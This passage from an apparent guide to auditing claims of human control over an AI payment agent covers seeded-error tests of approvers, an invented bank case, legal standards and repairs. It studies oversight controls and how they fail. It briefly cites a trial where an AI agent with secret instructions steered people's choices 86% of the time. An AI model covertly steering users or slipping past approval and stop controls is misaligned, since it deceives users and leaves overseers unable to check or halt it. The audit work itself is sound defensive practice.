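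Critics objected that OpenAI had defined the dates and questions too narrowly, since agents had misbehaved before and after that period. They also objected to the use of a model involved in the incident, and argued that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access aren't independent. METR partly concedes the last point, writing that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to them except where the report notes this.

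The report is good evidence of what the agents did in those few days, but not of how well people at OpenAI could control them, because the effectiveness of the company's safeguards was outside its scope. An assessor who publishes the terms of her access should therefore include the questions she wasn't allowed to ask.

More time doesn't solve the problem of redactions. METR later used about 11 weeks of internal data to assess the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain that the published version leaves out most of the decisive evidence, and that one planned check was dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic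 co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as necessary to protect commercial secrets and to avoid helping others speed up (post in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Watching and questioning the approver

Even complete and accurate records don't show whether the approver would notice a wrong payment. To find out, the assessor has to deal with the approver directly.

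She can start by watching some reviews, which may reveal habits the logs don't record, such as checking invoices on paper, asking a colleague about unfamiliar suppliers, or opening ten payments at once. People tend to work more carefully when someone is watching, so observation is a poor way to measure how often they make mistakes. But an approver who skips a required check while being watched probably skips it at other times too.

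Interviews are more useful when they involve a real case. The assessor can show an approver a payment from several months ago, with the decision hidden, and ask what she would check and what would make her reject it. The assessor should interview approvers separately, without their manager, and compare their answers with the logs, as investigators did with the operator's account of the Tempe crash.

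### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a known error that the assessor places among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research give two examples from US regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport security staff, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory doesn't. The researchers want AI companies to test their human reviewers in a similar way, and report that no AI company has published such a test.

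Suppose the bank's approvers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. If the bank had promised to catch at least 80%, this result wouldn't show whether it had kept that promise. With 300 out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 79%, which would show that the bank had missed its target. The interval is much wider for a single approver. One who catches four out of five has an interval of about 38% to 96%, which is too wide to justify ranking staff on such a test.

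The assessor also has to count false alarms, because an approver who rejects everything will catch every error. Hossain and colleagues could count them because half the requests in their test of approval screens were legitimate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives AI reviewers a clean copy of each scientific paper as well as copies with subtle, clear and blatant errors. It spreads the errors over several copies so that no single copy contains an unrealistic number. An assessor can test payment approvers in much the same way, though she shouldn't show one approver several versions of the same invoice.

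If she puts the errors directly into the approval queue, she tests only the approvers. But the bank may use a program to decide which payments a person sees. If that program sends 60% of faulty payments to the queue and approvers catch 75% of those, they catch only 45% of all faulty payments. To measure that combined figure, she has to introduce the errors before the program selects payments.

### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

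A seeded error may be much easier to spot than a real one. If the assessor always changes the amount, approvers may learn to check amounts and ignore forged invoices. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* warns that its seeded errors may not match those that occur naturally. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many real errors approvers catch. Seeded errors can also be harder to spot than real ones, which would make the approvers look worse than they are.

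The best source of seeded errors is the past mistakes of the agent version now in use, with the names and amounts changed.

The assessor can also compare the test results with the share of real errors that approvers caught. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated work, how serious it was, and whether someone found it during review, after review or once the work was in use. Suppose the bank's approvers caught 20 real errors in the past year and other people later found 30 that the approvers had missed. The approvers caught at most 40% of the real errors, since there may be others that nobody has found.

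Ghanem suggests expressing the difference by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. Here that is 60% divided by 25%, or 2.4. A result above 1 means reviewers miss the system's own errors more often than the seeded ones. Even if the true miss rate on seeded errors were 40%, the upper end of its interval, the result would be 1.5. The bank should therefore stop quoting 75% as its catch rate and design more realistic tests.

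### Running the test without causing harm

Some approvers will approve seeded payments, so the bank has to make sure that no money leaves. It can take these steps:

1. Give each seeded payment a hidden code that the payment system will refuse, and test the refusal before the first approver sees a case.
2. As a second safeguard, use a destination account that the bank owns.
3. Use invented suppliers, so that nobody phones a real one to accuse it of fraud.
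4. Keep the list of seeded cases with two people outside the payments team, one of whom is always available to call off the test.
5. Remove the cases from the accounts afterwards, and mark them in the logs so that a later assessor doesn't mistake them for real violations.

Approvers should know that tests take place, but not when. The bank should keep the number of seeded cases low. Forty among 12,400 payments is about one in 310, which adds little work and doesn't lead approvers to expect an error on every page. In decisions about people, such as loans, the assessor should use fictitious applicants so that no real applicant is delayed or refused because of the test.

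### Catching an error and understanding it

An approver may catch a seeded error without understanding the payment. She may reject every payment to a new account because a colleague told her to, or reject one because the supplier's name looks odd and never notice that the amount is wrong. The assessor should ask for a short reason with each rejection and count separately how many of the reasons identify the seeded error. If approvers reject 30 of the 40 payments with seeded errors and give the right reason for only 22, they have caught 75% of the errors but recognised 55%.

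Recognising a wrong figure is also different from resisting a bad recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. A bank whose agent also recommends suppliers should include some poor recommendations among the seeded cases.

Even a correct reason is evidence only about that case. A test in September can't establish what an approver understood on 14 March, because she may have learned from later mistakes or from the investigation itself. If she now explains clearly why she approved the 240,000 euros, she may be remembering her reasoning or working it out for the first time.

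## Reaching a finding and wording it

Suppose the assessor now has the records for the bank's claim that "a person approves every payment our agent makes and can stop it at any time". The claim covers a shorter period, 1 April to 30 June 2026. The data in this example are invented. The bank's payment system lists 12,400 payments for the period, and an approval server that the payments team doesn't control logs the approvals.

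### Results for the seven propositions

| Proposition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every payment has an approval | The server holds approvals for 12,388 payments. Three others have none, and nine fall in a two-hour gap in the log | Contradicted |
| 2. The approval came before the payment, from someone entitled to give it | True of all 12,388 recorded approvals, unknown for the nine payments in the gap | Undecidable |
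| 3. The screen showed the payee, the amount and the bank account | Until 2 June the screen omitted the account number | Contradicted |
| 4. The review lasted at least three minutes | Reviews of that length needed 9.5 hours a day, and the bank staffed four | Contradicted |
| 5. The version in force sent every payment for approval | On 19 May a setting exempted payments below €500 for six hours | Contradicted |
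| 6. Rejections held | None of the six rejected payments went out without a new approval | Supported |
| 7. A stop command halts payments | In one drill, the agent created no new payments after 40 seconds, but 31 queued payments went out | Contradicted |

The three payments without approval went out on 19 May while the exemption was in force, so they contradict propositions 1 and 5 together. Each was below €500, so the finding should give their total as less than €1,500.

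The bank approved about 190 payments per working day. The four staffed hours were enough for 80 three-minute reviews, or about 42% of the payments. Reviewing every payment would have left about 76 seconds for each. The assessor and the bank had agreed beforehand that when an approver has several payments open at once, the minutes count only once, so overlapping reviews don't add review time. The bank could challenge the result by showing that approvers worked another five and a half hours a day that the roster left out.

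The missing account number mattered most for 214 payments to suppliers whose accounts had changed. The approvers could not see the new numbers on the screen where they approved the payments. Some or all of the 214 may have gone to the right account, but nobody can tell from the approvals.

Proposition 6 is supported because the server keeps rejections in a separate log, which has no gap. Six successes are weak evidence that future rejections will hold, though. Even if one rejection in three failed to hold, six in a row would hold about 9% of the time.

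The drill contradicts proposition 7 because the 31 queued payments left after the agreed limit of sixty seconds.

### The claim as a whole and what can replace it

The evidence contradicts both halves of the original claim. Three payments had no approval, and 31 payments kept running after a stop command. The short reviews and the incomplete screen affect how much the other approvals count as evidence of human control, but they are not needed to reach this finding.

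The records do support a narrower statement:

> From 1 April to 30 June 2026, the bank's payment system listed 12,400 payments by the agent. For 12,388 of them, the logs show an approval before payment from the account of someone entitled to approve it. Three payments below €500 went out on 19 May without approval. For the other nine, logs were lost, so we cannot tell whether they were approved. Until 2 June, the approval screen did not show the payee's account number. There were enough staff to review at most about 42% of payments for three minutes each. None of the six payments recorded as rejected went out. In one stop drill, the agent created no new payments after 40 seconds, but 31 queued payments still went out.

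The bank will probably prefer the wording "a person approved 99.9% of payments". The figure is correct, but a customer who reads it will assume the person had time to check each payment and could see where the money was going. The sentences about the screen and the staffing therefore have to stay next to the count.

The finding also has to keep the words "the bank's payment system listed", because the assessor has not checked the list against the clearing system and so can't rule out a payment missing from the list.

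### The nine payments in the gap

The server has no approval for the three payments of 19 May, which is good evidence that nobody approved them. Its entry numbers for that day have no break, and it recorded approvals for larger payments during the same six hours, so an approval for any of the three should have been in the log. The history of settings also explains how the three payments avoided the queue. The server has no approval for the nine payments in the gap either, but the log that should contain any approvals for them no longer exists, so this is not good evidence that nobody approved them.

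The assessor should report the loss as a separate finding about record-keeping, stating when it began and ended, what caused it, and whether it came before or after her preservation notice. She should also name the record that would have settled the point, such as a backup of the server's log or the approval numbers in the payment system, if that system stores them. An approver's recollection in September that he approved all nine doesn't replace the log.

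Reporting the approval rate as a range is more honest than giving a single percentage. The rate was 99.90% if nobody approved any of the nine payments, and 99.98% if someone approved them all. The assessor should also give the values of the nine payments, because one of them might be larger than the other eight together.

### Who should bear the uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information, and whether missing information should ever count as a violation. Accountants, regulators and courts have each had to settle these questions for their own purposes.

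ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, is a standard for accountants issued by the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. Under it, an accountant who can't get enough evidence must give a qualified conclusion, give no conclusion, or withdraw. In a qualified conclusion, the accountant accepts the statement "except for" the matter in question. The accountant rejects the statement, in an adverse conclusion, when its errors are both material and pervasive, for example because they affect a substantial proportion of what it covers.

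The nine payments alone would probably lead to a qualification at most. But when an accountant also knows of material errors, the report must clearly describe both the errors and the missing evidence. The short reviews affected more than half the payments, so an adverse conclusion on the whole claim seems likely. The standard also allows separate conclusions on separate aspects, so the bank could keep a clean conclusion on rejections.

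Under Article 5(2) of both the EU and UK GDPR, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must comply with the law's main principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the UK regulator's draft guidance on automated decisions also stresses clear records. A lender that has lost its records of nine loan decisions may therefore be unable to demonstrate compliance, even if a person reviewed all nine. The regulator can find that the lender has not demonstrated compliance without deciding whether anyone reviewed the decisions. This burden would not normally apply to a bank's payments to supplier companies, and other regulators have different rules.

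In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a missing video. Richard Hoffer had sued police officers for excessive force. One officer testified that he had used his taser on Hoffer twice, but that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer asked the judge to tell the jury it could assume the video was unfavourable to the officers. The judge refused, the jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the judgment.

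The Second Circuit held that when electronic records are lost, a federal court may allow that inference only if the party that lost them probably meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Negligence is not enough because, according to the official note to the rule (reproduced in Utah Courts, 2017), information lost through negligence may have favoured either side. A court can still order milder measures to repair the harm the loss did to the other party.

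The trial judge in Hoffer's case also doubted that the first video had ever existed. The taser's log showed a test at the start of the shift and only one later use, lasting eight seconds, although the officer admitted to two. The judge thought both might have fallen within those eight seconds. An assessor faces the same difficulty when a log records fewer events than people describe.

| Setting | Consequence of losing the log for the nine payments | Who bears most of the uncertainty |
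|---|---|---|
| Assurance under ISAE 3000 | A qualified conclusion or none, if the nine could matter to readers | The bank, which loses its clean conclusion |
| A regulator applying Article 5(2) | Possible failure to demonstrate compliance, where the article covers the decision | The organisation |
| A US federal court | No assumption against the bank unless it meant to deprive the other side of the log | Usually the party that has to prove its case |

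The fairest rule for a human-control claim is that each side must prove what it asserts. The bank asserts that a person approved every payment, so if a log is lost, its claim should not be found "supported". Anyone who asserts that nobody approved the nine payments also needs evidence, and a missing log doesn't prove that nobody approved them.

This can reward a bank for losing its worst records, because "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". The separate finding on record-keeping removes some of that reward. A customer can remove more by writing a presumption into its contract that a payment without a surviving approval counts as unapproved when the two sides calculate refunds or decide on repairs. If the assessor applies such a presumption, she should say so, or readers will think she has evidence of nine more violations. If she finds that someone deleted the log to hide its contents,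 she should also report the evidence for that, since it makes an innocent explanation of the nine payments much less likely.

### Failed control, legal liability and blame

A finding that human control failed doesn't establish that the bank broke the law. The three payments of 19 May might have settled genuine invoices on time. Whether the bank's public sentence misled anyone in the legal sense depends on the contract, the applicable law, who relied on it and what they lost. Human control can also fail without causing a loss, and a careful approver can still make an expensive mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit their verdicts to the stated policy and leave compliance and liability to others.

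The UK's ICO has published a finding that shows how to word such a result. Many employers had described their recruitment software as supporting human decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's conclusion that many of them "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". The words "many" and "likely" show how far the evidence goes. The passage then explains which legal provisions cover such decisions and says that more safeguards will have to apply, but it doesn't declare any particular employer liable.

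Blaming individual approvers needs even more care, because several of the bank's failures were outside their control. No approver received the three exempted payments. The screen left out the number that approvers needed to compare for the 214 changed accounts. They also couldn't have spent three minutes on each of 190 payments in four hours. Someone changed the setting on 19 May, and the log may contain that person's account name, but they may have been following an instruction. The assessor should ask why the change was possible and leave any disciplinary question to a process in which the person can respond.

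Small changes in wording can prevent a finding from making accusations that the evidence doesn't support.

| Draft wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff failed to approve 12 payments" | It treats nine missing records as violations and blames staff for a setting | "Three payments bypassed approval because of a setting. Records for nine others are lost" |
| "Approvers rushed their reviews" | It blames people for the roster | "The bank staffed four of the 9.5 hours a day that its three-minute minimum required" |
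| "Approvers overlooked 214 changed accounts" | They could not see the account numbers on that screen | "The screen omitted the account number for 214 payments to changed accounts" |
| "The bank misled its customers" | It decides a legal question | "The bank's statement was untrue for April to June 2026" |

The assessor should keep her verdicts separate from her recommendations, as the IAASB requires of accountants. Otherwise a manager may treat a verdict of "contradicted" as a suggestion for improvement.

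### Repairs and retests

The most urgent job is to check the 214 payments to changed accounts by calling each supplier on a number the bank held before the change. The other repairs are below.

| Failure | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Exempted payments | Make the payment system refuse any payment without an approval number, and require two people to change a threshold | Send test payments of €499 and €501, then match every payment in the next quarter with its approval |
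| Lost log | Copy the approval log continuously to a second location | Restore two hours of it from the copy |
| Missing account number | Show the number, and mark any account that has changed | Inspect saved screens from after 2 June, and seed some payments with a false change of account |
| Too few reviewer-hours | Staff at least 9.5 hours a day, and more at the end of the month | Compare hours and payments for each day |
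| Queue that ignores the stop | Make the stop command hold queued payments too | Repeat the drill with a full queue, once at night and once at a weekend |
| Unverified list of payments | Obtain the clearing system's records | Match the two lists in both directions |

Repairs don't change the verdicts for April to June. The bank added the account number to the screen on 2 June, and the finding should mention this. Proposition 3 is still contradicted, because the claim covers the whole period. A "supported" verdict would need a new period that begins after the last repair.

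The bank could also change its claim. If it can spare only four hours a day for review, it has time for 80 three-minute reviews. It could use them for the largest payments and those to new or changed accounts, let the agent make the rest without approval, and tell customers which payments a person approves.
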